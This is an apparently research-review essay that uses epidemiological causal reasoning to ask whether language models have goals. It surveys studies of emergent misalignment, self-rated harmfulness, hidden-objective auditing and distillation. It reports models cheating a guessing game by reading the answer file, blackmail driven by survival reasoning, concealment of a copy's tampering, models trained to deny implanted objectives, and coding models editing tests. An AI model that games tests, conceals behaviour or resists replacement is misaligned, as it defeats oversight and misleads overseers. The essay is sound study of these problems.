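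The same must be true for any other variable, including a later outcome such as death, even if something confounds its relation to the factor. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used deaths to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular questionnaire with five statements. A single factor fits the answers well. In an earlier study of almost 13,000 people, the most satisfied third were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as the least satisfied third. When the statements were taken separately, the risk ratio was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four of them and 0.98 for the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing".

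The test confirmed that this pattern was not due to chance, with a statistic of 57 when it should have been around 4 if the structural model were true. But with over 12,000 people, the test could detect even a small departure from the model, so a single factor may still be a good approximation for some purposes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't want researchers to abandon the scale, which may still be a good summary of how satisfied people are. They also point out that dropping the fifth statement might make the others behave alike with respect to death but not some other outcome. Passing the test with many treatments and outcomes would be much stronger evidence that a factor is a cause.

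A second version of the test does not require estimating the strengths. If researchers compare at least three groups, the ratio between the changes in two indicators has to be the same in every comparison. This version suits experiments on language models, because researchers can apply as many treatments as their budget allows.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

One recent experiment looks like good evidence for a single factor. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, both of which can cause emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by training the models further on correct trivia answers or secure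 code. Including the originals, they had 15 versions to compare.

They measured each version in three ways, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmful output, they gave it 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, dangerous advice and similar content, collected ten answers to each, and had GPT-4.1 score the worst. For stated intent, they had it choose between a harmless and a harmful option in hypothetical situations. For self-rated harmfulness, they had it describe itself in four ways. One of these was indirect. They asked it to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

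The averages over the three model sizes were:

| Training | Harmful output | Stated harmful intent | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for harmful output and 0 for harmful intent. Across the 15 versions, the rank correlation was 0.90 between output and intent, 0.89 between intent and self-rating, and 0.79 between output and self-rating. Vaugrante and colleagues infer that the measures reflect "a shared underlying alignment state", and their argument is reasonable. The training data included no requests for the models to describe themselves, yet the self-ratings rose with misalignment and fell after realignment, in several formats. Training on trivia questions would be unlikely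 to move all three measures in the same direction if they were unrelated.

The rival explanation is that the same fine-tuning changed each measure separately. Training on wrong answers might make a model more likely to write harmful text, pick the bad option in a quiz and call itself bad, without a single state causing all three. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

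The correlations cannot decide between these explanations, because they are about as high as the rival one would predict. Suppose that each measure ranks the three original models lowest, the six realigned ones in the middle and the six misaligned ones highest, and that the order within each group is pure chance. The average ranks of the groups are then 2, 6.5 and 12.5, against 8 overall, and the expected correlation between any two measures is

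$$\frac{3(2-8)^2 + 6(6.5-8)^2 + 6(12.5-8)^2}{280} \approx 0.87,$$

where 280 is the total squared deviation of the ranks 1 to 15 from their average. So any two measures that rise after the first round of training and partly recover after the second would have a correlation of around 0.87, even if nothing else connected them. A factor analysis would not help much either. Three measures have only three correlations, and a model with three adjustable strengths can usually match them.

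The averages reported by Vaugrante and colleagues allow a rough test of whether a single factor was structural, though they did not run one themselves. Training on wrong trivia raised harmful output by 0.64, twice the 0.32 rise from insecure code. If the training acted through one factor, stated intent should also have risen about twice as much with trivia as with code, but it rose almost five times as much (0.92 compared with 0.19). Training on correct trivia then undid 90% of the rise in stated intent but only 44% of the rise in harmful output.

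One factor could still be responsible if the measures do not change linearly with it. For example, scoring only the worst of ten answers makes the score for harmful output slow to recover. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in twenty will give at least one in about 40% of sets of ten. But if a higher level of the factor always meant a higher score on every measure, all three measures should rank the groups in the same order. They do not, because the realigned trivia models had slightly more harmful output than the models trained on insecure code, but much lower scores for intent and self-rating.

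This evidence is only suggestive. The gap in harmful output is just 0.04, and each figure is an average over three models of different sizes. The models trained on code also tended to give irrelevant answers. Vaugrante and colleagues scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the self-rating formats, which may have inflated those scores. The best reading is probably that fine-tuning caused a broad shift and also affected each measure differently.

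A stronger test would use many more kinds of training, including some that should affect only one measure. For instance, researchers could train a model to describe itself as harmful without showing it any harmful answers. If its output also became more harmful, the self-description could be part of a network in which one behaviour brings on others, as symptoms can. If nothing else changed, self-ratings would be a poor indicator of whatever produces harmful output.

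### Who decides what the goal is?

Even if one factor passed all these tests, someone would still have to decide whether it was a goal and, if so, which one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure this objectively. They start from other researchers' definition, which says that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as effectively as possible. By this definition, a mouse in a maze is directed at the cheese if it always heads for it, but not if it wanders at random.

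Their most important objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some described more narrowly than others. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it would take the same route through the maze in each case. The coding model might aim to pass these tests, pass any tests, satisfy whoever is scoring it, or finish as soon as possible. An experimenter can find a situation where two of these goals would lead to different behaviour, but can always describe another goal by adding a condition.

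An agent's goal is harder to infer from its behaviour when other agents are involved. If two mice are competing for one piece of cheese and the first moves away, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. The answer depends on what it expects the second mouse to think, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. Hundreds of agents that read one another's messages, like those in the Hugging Face incident, would be far harder to analyse.

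Rajcic and Søgaard do not think looking inside the system solves the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against goals inside models, because the two groups had learned to do different things, and anyone could presumably have told them apart by giving them examples of each task. The classifier may have failed only because raw weights are a bad place to look.

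They conclude that when we measure goal-directedness, we measure how well a certain way of describing a system fits it, not a property of the system itself. They would prefer to run agents in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents want.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the **intentional stance**. Researchers in model forensics similarly define motives by how well they explain behaviour across contexts. This in effect answers Rajcic and Søgaard, because a description can make testable predictions without being the only correct one. If Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy, it should also take shortcuts in tedious tasks that don't involve type errors. People who disagree about what laziness is can still agree on whether it does.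 Whether it wants to save effort or to finish quickly matters only where the two motives would lead it to act differently, and researchers can create such a situation.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools. Their objection about fine descriptions is correct but barely weakens this modest notion of a motive. A bigger problem is that a factor can predict behaviour without causing it. The social integration score predicted heart disease, although three of its four parts seemed to make no difference. So the intentional stance justifies talking about a model's goal to predict what the model will do, but not treating the goal as an exposure or a mediator, because both of these have to be causes.

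### Evidence to match the claim

*Position* argues that researchers should distinguish between behavioural, functional and causal claims. A behavioural claim is about how often a model does something in a given setting. A functional claim is about the behaviour's effects, such as whether people are misled. A causal claim is about why the model behaves that way, and it requires experiments that change the suspected cause and test rival explanations such as habit or role-play. Researchers who write about intent are making a causal claim, even if they have only measured behaviour. By this standard, Vaugrante and colleagues have good causal evidence that fine-tuning changed each measure, because they controlled the fine-tuning, but they have only correlations to suggest that a shared state underlies the measures.

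Two experiments in *Position* give further reasons for caution. In the first, the researchers scored the same set of answers for emergent misalignment in several ways. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model acted as judge and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted. In the second, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar data. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A study that finds a similar rate after training on harmful data may therefore have measured the effect of any unusual training. Domingues and colleagues' controls do not rule this out, because they consisted of good answers, which are not unusual. If odd tastes in art can raise the same score as insecure code, it is harder to interpret a raised score as a sign of one malicious goal.

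*Position* also objects that researchers use the same term for different things. One benchmark for "situational awareness" gives models tasks to carry out on a Linux computer, while another mostly asks them questions. VanderWeele makes a similar complaint about psychology, where a questionnaire meant to measure hope includes a statement about having been successful in life. Both argue that researchers should define what they are looking for before choosing indicators. For a goal, this would mean stating beforehand which behaviours it should produce and which it should not.

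There is a serious argument against demanding so much evidence. As *Position* acknowledges, people used calls for more evidence to delay tobacco regulation long after the harm was apparent, and a hidden goal in a powerful model could do great damage while researchers argued about factors. The paper answers that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody describes it as proof of intent. After realignment, for example, the trivia models hardly ever stated a harmful intention, but the smaller ones still produced a lot of harmful text. A company with such a model should therefore test its output again and not rely on the model's descriptions of itself, whether or not a single state produces both.

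## Can a goal be measured or changed directly?

A company can examine its model more closely than a doctor can examine a patient. It can question the model, read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, and record the numbers the model computed at every step. It can also alter the reasoning or the numbers and let the model continue. If the model's answers, reasoning or numbers measured a goal, the company could use that measurement in the mediation formulas in place of the variable it could not observe. But the measurement would have to respond to the goal of passing tests, and not to the model's suspicion that it is being tested, a tone of voice or anything else that can lead to the same edits.

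### The model's own account

The easiest way to measure a model's goal is to ask the model. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues questioned Kimi K2 Thinking after a game in which it had to find a secret number with a limited number of guesses. After each guess, a program reported whether the number was higher or lower, but the report was wrong 30% of the time. The program's code also revealed the location of the file that held the number, and in 76.8% of runs the model read the file. When the researchers asked in the first person whether this had been a legitimate solution, the model said yes about 80% of the time. When they asked in the third person, it never said yes.

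Singh and colleagues see some rationalisation in this. The model's reasoning often ran to hundreds of paragraphs, so it may also have convinced itself that using the file was allowed. Either way, an investigator would have recorded a misunderstanding after asking only the first question, or deliberate cheating after asking only the second.

The funding email allows a more direct check. In the runs where Kimi K2.5 warned investors about the surveillance, the researchers had it justify its changes to the email. We can compare the reasons it gave with the effect of removing each reason from the task:

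| Reason | Justifications that gave it | Fall in whistleblowing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 9 points |
| Ethical concern | 84% | 30 points |

The model gave human rights as a reason least often, but human rights had by far the largest effect in the experiments. When the researchers instead made the model rank its five main motives, it most often put human rights first, in line with that result. The model's account was therefore somewhat informative, but without the experiments nobody would have known which way of asking to trust.

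### Reasoning that researchers can edit

The chain of thought is a better candidate for a mediator, because it comes between the prompt and the action and researchers can change it. A model draws each new sentence at random, with probabilities that depend only on its fixed weights and the text so far. If researchers stop a run and draw the next sentence again, no hidden difference between the two versions can affect both the new sentence and the later action. This rules out confounding of the mediator, which epidemiologists can rarely do, as long as the mediator is the text itself.

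Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this to study the blackmail scenario. They took four open models and collected 20 chains of thought from each that had ended in blackmail. For every sentence, they went back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Often the model wrote the same idea again a few sentences later, so they kept redrawing until the idea was gone from the whole text. They then compared how often the model ended with each of six kinds of response, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. If $p(a)$ is the probability of response $a$ with the original sentence and $p'(a)$ the probability without its content, their measure of the sentence's effect is

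$$\sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)},$$

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four redraws. Their effect on the response was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of a model's continuations ended in blackmail, an effect of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points in that share. Sentences stating a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations, and that the decision came from noticing the secret and planning how to use it.

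This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not cause the blackmail. It is much weaker evidence against self-preservation as a motive, because a motive can affect what the model does without the model stating it. The model was planning to blackmail an employee of the company that meant to replace it, so a drive to survive could have produced the plan. The threat of replacement also stayed in the prompt, which edits to the reasoning could not change.

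The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on where the inserted text comes from. In earlier experiments, researchers often inserted sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such handwritten sentences with ones the model had produced at the same point to express the same kind of thought, such as doubt or an ethical concern. The handwritten sentences changed the final behaviour very little, while some of the model's own sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Models often ignored the handwritten text or quickly overrode it, so a handwritten edit that has no effect is poor evidence that the thought doesn't matter.

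A chain of thought can also carry the influence of something that doesn't appear in it. Macar and colleagues gave a smaller model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the beginning of this text under the same question without the hint and let the model finish. The more text they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps instead of corrupting one. For instance, models given the hint wrote "Wait", which often begins a change of mind, 30% less frequently.

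Copying and pasting is enough to create the combination that Pearl's indirect effect requires, in which the exposure is absent but the mediator is as it would have been with the exposure. The result does not estimate the average indirect effect, which would require pasting a random sample of the hinted texts, because the researchers chose texts that had reached the hinted answer. But the method works, and it shows why reading the reasoning is not enough. If a hint can steer the reasoning without appearing in it, a goal may do the same.

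When DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering by an earlier copy of itself, its reasoning often mentioned that they were the same model. Singh and colleagues resampled such sentences until none remained, and concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Concealment had fallen to 7.4% when the source of the tampering was a developer instead of the copy, so these sentences seem to account for about a third of the source's effect. The rest may have come through reasoning that did not mention the earlier copy.

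Singh and colleagues also looked for the sentences that mattered most, but in only two runs, so we don't know whether R1 was responding to the idea of shared values or to any mention of the copy. Concealment fell sharply when they removed the line of the note in which the earlier copy hoped its successor would understand. If R1 did want to stay consistent with the earlier copy, that motive was fragile, because a lasting goal should not depend so much on one sentence.

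The guessing game shows that a single run can mislead an investigator. Some of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs began with thoughts about the rules and the grading, while others began with the problem itself. The model cheated far more often in the first kind. To test whether the opening mattered, the researchers had the model continue from two different first paragraphs. It cheated in 96 of 147 runs after one and 63 of 167 after the other, an odds ratio of about 3.1. The weights and the task were the same, so any lasting goal was too. An investigator can learn about the state of one run from its chain of thought, but needs many runs to learn about the model.

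### Features inside the model

The text is only part of what a model computes. For each word or fragment it processes, it also produces long lists of numbers, called **activations**. Researchers often study them with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few items from a very large catalogue. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, and they can strengthen it by adding its direction to the activations. If $h$ is the list of activations and $d$ the direction, **steering** replaces $h$ with

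$$h + \alpha d,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method to find what changes inside GPT-4o when narrow training makes it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned copies on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active on a set of test questions. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

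The strongest feature was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters, so it was named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Among the models examined, the change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. Its activity increased even in models trained on only 5% bad data, which still scored zero for misalignment. Chen and others (2025) have used similar directions, called persona vectors, to control character traits during fine-tuning.

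This is better evidence than a correlation between behaviours, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as a result. But they probably did not change a goal. The other nine features include sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. None of these is a result a model could try to bring about. A model that plays a villain or writes satire will give harmful answers whether or not it aims to cause harm.

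The features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while the satire feature did lead to factual errors. No fine-tuned model misbehaved in quite the same way as a model steered with a single feature. If a single goal lay behind emergent misalignment, none of these features fully measured it.

A later study found a feature that looks even less like a goal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to find features that had contributed to particular answers, and not merely features that could produce such answers. They collected good and bad answers by one model to the same questions. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely an answer would have been if that feature had been at its average level. With $a$ for the activations,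 $\bar a$ for their average and $g$ for the rate at which the answer becomes less likely as the activations change, the estimate is

$$-(g \cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

The first factor measures how much the feature could raise the probability of the answer, and the second measures how active it was. A feature scores highly only if both are large. The formula is an approximation, so the researchers checked the highest-scoring features by steering.

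Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this for two kinds of bad behaviour: emergent misalignment in a model trained on inaccurate health information, and a model's tendency to validate users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with one feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other feature they tested. They call it the "provocative" feature. Its characteristic words include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active in heated political writing. A shared tone could explain the overlap, which they find surprising. An over-the-top writer may rant about humanity in one conversation and enthusiastically endorse a user's delusion in another, without a purpose that connects the two.

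Even a feature with a more promising label would be hard to interpret, because steering changes several things at once. Wang and colleagues' ten features point in partly similar directions, so strengthening one also slightly strengthens the others. The team added a feature's direction to the activations for every word, at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%, much like giving a patient the largest dose they can tolerate. Such a test shows that the feature can cause the behaviour at that dose, but the model may never reach that level by itself.

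Weakening a feature in a misaligned model is a better test, because the feature was already there. But it can stop the behaviour without changing the goal, just as making the test files read-only would stop the coding model from editing them. To show that they had changed a goal, researchers would need evidence that the model now worked towards a different result in varied situations, while its knowledge, skill and tone stayed much the same. Both Wang and colleagues and Dupre la Tour and Mossing mainly graded answers to questions, which cannot show this.

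### Goals that researchers implanted

Researchers can test a measurement on models whose goals they already know. Anthropic created such a model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The scores in training often come from a reward model, which has learned to imitate human judgement. The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate. They used documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that the biases were real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five as well.

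The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned they would score highly. If the model had learned a separate habit for each of the 47, those habits would not have extended to the other five. This is unusually good evidence for a goal, and it does not depend on looking inside the model. The researchers had controlled the model's beliefs, so they could predict what it would do in new situations if its goal was a high score.

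They also trained the model never to admit its reasons, then gave it to four teams of investigators who did not know what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data found the answer, and the fourth did not. The fastest team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one connected with biases in reward models.

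Anthropic also searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and found the incriminating documents equally well. The success of the features therefore did not show that they had revealed a secret held in the model. The features were more useful than text search when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. A search for similar text found only recipes, but the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate.

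This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring and changing the missing variable, but features about biases in reward models may represent what the model believed rather than what it wanted. A model adds chocolate if it wants a high score and believes that chocolate will earn one, so removing either the desire or the belief would stop it. To tell the two apart, the researchers could switch off the features and tell the model in its prompt about a new bias. If the model exploited the new bias, that would show it still wanted the score.

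### How often audits succeed

One model and four teams cannot show how well such methods work in general. To test them more broadly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using either documents that described each behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that taught them to imitate denials or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

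An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference when the models had learned from demonstrations, and lowered success on average after the stronger training. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest.

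Steering the models to be more honest reduced success to 22.3%, because they often confessed to misalignment they did not have. A measurement can also contain the right information but be of no use to someone without the right hypothesis. This happened with a behaviour close to that of our coding model. When some models could not solve a programming problem, they wrote in the expected test results and presented this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agents didn't work out what to look for. They asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

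Many of the 14 behaviours are habits of style, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, so an audit can find one without finding a goal. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often an audit would report one in a model that has none. These false positives matter a great deal if hidden goals are rare. Suppose that one model in twenty has a hidden goal, and that an audit detects half of these but also reports a goal in 10% of the other models. Of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 25 and wrongly flag 95, so about four in five of its findings would be false.

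In a newer method, researchers train a second model to imitate the suspect one, then question the second model instead. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, took the 14 *AuditBench* models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They recorded each model's answers to ordinary chat questions and trained the original Llama model to imitate them. They hoped that the newly trained model would pick up the hidden behaviour more easily than the habit of concealing it.

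The students confessed more often than the teachers. With the prompt that most encouraged disclosure, the students confessed in 65% of answers and the teachers in 22%; with a neutral prompt, the rates were 16% and 4%. The students' rates are somewhat inflated because they are the highest from any point in training, although the researchers report that the result does not depend on this choice. They also checked for false confessions by using a teacher with nothing to hide. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, its student confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5%, partly because even the untrained student invented such motives when pressed.

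The students did not simply learn the behaviour from examples. The habit of growing more cheerful over a conversation cannot appear in a single answer, yet the student confessed to it in more than 80% of its answers. When Prasanna and colleagues removed every answer that showed the hidden behaviour, the confession rates did not change significantly. Traits can pass between closely related models through text that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect other researchers have called subliminal learning.

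The method worked poorly in two other cases. A smaller student from a different base model confessed in only 18% of answers, less often than the teachers did. When the teachers had received the stronger training against confession, students confessed in just 7%. Those teachers may have been better at passing on concealment, or they may no longer have represented their own behaviour in a form a student could learn to report. Evidence from a tool that translates activations into words supports the second explanation. The tool named the hidden behaviour 32% to 41% of the time in teachers with the weaker training, but only 5% or 6% of the time in those with the stronger training. A confession is a self-report, so it can reveal only what some model has learned about itself. These teachers had read thousands of documents describing their behaviour, whereas a model that acquired a goal from rewards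 might have no such description to pass on.

### Are implanted goals too easy to find?

A diagnostic test usually looks better in patients with severe disease than in the people who come to an ordinary clinic. Audits may likewise look better on models with implanted goals than on models whose goals arose in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. Then they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations. With this addition, the baking model began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista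 and a quantum physicist.

An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. When it could ask no questions, it was still right in 82% of cases. An agent that could only talk to the models was right in 39%, even with 50 questions. The fine-tuning had changed how the models processed all text, including text unrelated to it.

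Minder and colleagues think the mark is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by treating every input as related to baking. When they mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, although some models also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A goal that developed during varied training on thousands of tasks might be just as hard to detect.

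This may help to explain the results of *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that were all about one fictional model and its behaviour, and others on demonstrations mixed equally with ordinary conversations. Tools that read activations helped only with the models trained on documents. We would expect this if the tools were partly detecting a narrow training set, but the two kinds of training also differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

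Implanted goals could also be harder to find in one respect, because researchers trained these models not to reveal them. A model with a naturally acquired goal may never have had such training. The Anthropic model readily disclosed its goal of getting high scores until the researchers trained it not to. The success rate for finding implanted goals could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for natural ones, and it is least reliable for methods that depend on reading activations.

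Better test cases would be models whose goals developed during ordinary training but had an origin researchers knew. The models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's production training come close, because the researchers also had copies that they had prevented from cheating. Auditors could try to identify which models had learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues tested a similar model, which had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active in it. So a feature they had found using artificial bad advice also detected something in a more realistic case, though it could as easily have been a character as a goal.

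## Which of Hill's nine viewpoints still work when the target is a goal?

Researchers cannot yet read a model's goal from its answers, reasoning or activations with any confidence, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, which is what Hill's viewpoints are for. The imaginary company has two claims to judge. The claim about behaviour is that rewarding models for passing visible tests makes them edit tests. The claim about the goal is that the reward does this by giving models the goal of passing tests. The company has records of the reward and the edits but not of the goal, which makes some viewpoints much less useful than others.

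### Strength

To judge strength, an investigator needs to know how often the outcome occurs with and without the exposure. Hill noted that smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. He could easily think of something else in smokers' lives, such as a lack of exercise, that might explain the difference in thrombosis. But a hidden cause of the difference in lung cancer would have to be so closely tied to smoking that somebody should have noticed it.

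Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a hidden feature multiplies the risk of lung cancer by $k$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have this feature, the ratio of their death rates is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)p_1}{1+(k-1)p_0} < \frac{p_1}{p_0},$$

however large $k$ is. To produce a ratio of nine, the feature must be more than nine times as common among smokers. If 90% of smokers had it, fewer than 10% of non-smokers could.

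A company that assigns rewards at random has already dealt with confounders, so a strong effect on behaviour is mainly evidence that small errors, such as those of a careless judge, are not responsible. The exposed models edited tests six times as often as the unexposed ones. If a goal accounts for the whole difference, the reward must have made that goal at least six times as common. The same minimum applies to anything else that could account for the whole difference, such as a belief about being tested, so the strength of the effect does not help the company choose between the goal and the belief.

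The ratio also depends on how common other causes are, as Höfler points out. Suppose the reward makes a model edit tests in 20% of the tasks where it would otherwise have left them alone. If other causes already lead to edits in 1% of tasks, the reward raises the rate to 20.8%, which is about 21 times as high. If other causes lead to edits in 40%, the reward raises the rate to 52%, only 1.3 times as high. AI researchers therefore influence the ratio through the tasks they choose.

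### Consistency

Hill wanted different people to have found the association by different methods, because repeating a study exactly also repeats its flaws. In an example he borrowed from a colleague, researchers ask patients awaiting surgery for a peptic ulcer about recent crises at home and compare their answers with those of hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital if his ulcer perforates, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and every exact repetition of the study will find the same thing.

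Studies of language models could easily share errors like this. Many use the same eight questions to look for emergent misalignment, and models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same public text. If the results for any two of $n$ models have a correlation of $\rho$, then for estimating an average effect the models are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The AI Security Institute's study covered 23 models. With a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth about two, and even with a correlation of 0.1 only about seven. Those correlations are illustrations, but the calculation shows how little a long list of models may add.

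Shimonovich and colleagues make a similar point using GRADE, the system that medical reviewers most often use to rate how certain their evidence is. Reviewers lower the rating when studies disagree and nobody can explain why, but they don't raise it when studies agree, because the studies may all have the same bias. Disagreement is less worrying when it can be explained. Höfler gives the example of blood transfusions, which can transmit HIV only where the blood contains the virus, so two studies could both be right even if they find different risks.

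The claim about the goal depends less on whether many models behave alike than on whether one model behaves consistently across many situations, because having a goal partly means working towards the same result in varied situations. The models that misbehaved only when a question resembled their training data did badly by this standard. Even consistent behaviour would not settle the matter, because a model might suspect a test in every situation, and that suspicion would then be the constant error.

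### Specificity

Specificity has the worst reputation of the nine viewpoints. In 1958, Joseph Berkson argued that smoking probably did not cause lung cancer, because smokers also had higher rates of many other diseases (Blanchard, 2022, *Specificity of association in epidemiology*). Hill answered by comparing the size of each increase. If smoking raised deaths from other causes by 10% or even 50%, but deaths from lung cancer by 900% or more, the association would still be specific in its magnitude. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, reject specificity as a general rule because one cause can have many effects.

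The epidemiologist Noel Weiss partly defended specificity in 2002 with the example of bicycle helmets, whose wearers should have fewer head injuries but just as many broken legs. If they also had fewer broken legs, that would cast doubt on the theory that helmets work. Höfler extends this to any causal graph. Another outcome should be associated with the exposure if, and only if, it lies on the path from the exposure to the outcome of interest or results from that outcome.

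Shimonovich and colleagues recommend looking for these "falsification outcomes" instead of specificity itself. In their example, overcrowding may explain why people who drink more have more tuberculosis. Drinking does not cause head lice, but overcrowding spreads them. If heavier drinkers still have more lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the tuberculosis result is doubtful too. Blanchard describes a real case in which women who took hormone replacement therapy had less cardiovascular disease but also fewer violent deaths. Hormones could hardly have prevented the violent deaths, so some other difference between the women, probably their social position, more likely explained both results.

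The company can apply the same reasoning to the claim about the goal. Suppose it predicts that a model with the goal of passing tests will edit tests that fail and leave alone those that already pass. The model should also be no more inclined than before to flatter users or recommend dangerous medicines, since neither helps a program to pass. A model that had taken on a malicious character would probably do worse on the medical questions, and a model with a habit of changing every test file it opened would also change the tests that passed. If the company finds neither worse medical answers nor changes to passing tests, it has good evidence against both alternative explanations, even though it hasn't observed the goal.

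If a model has a goal, its behaviour should be specific in its result but flexible in its means. For example, it might pass tests by editing them, by redefining equality, or by recognising the test and returning the expected answer. A model acting from habit would use the same means even if the result varied.

Blanchard argues that specificity depends on how varied the associated outcomes are, not only on how many there are. An investigator who listed the 52 strange behaviours in Anthropic's audit by subject would have called the effect of the training highly non-specific, but all of them served the same goal, a high score. The investigator would have to suspect that goal before seeing the pattern.

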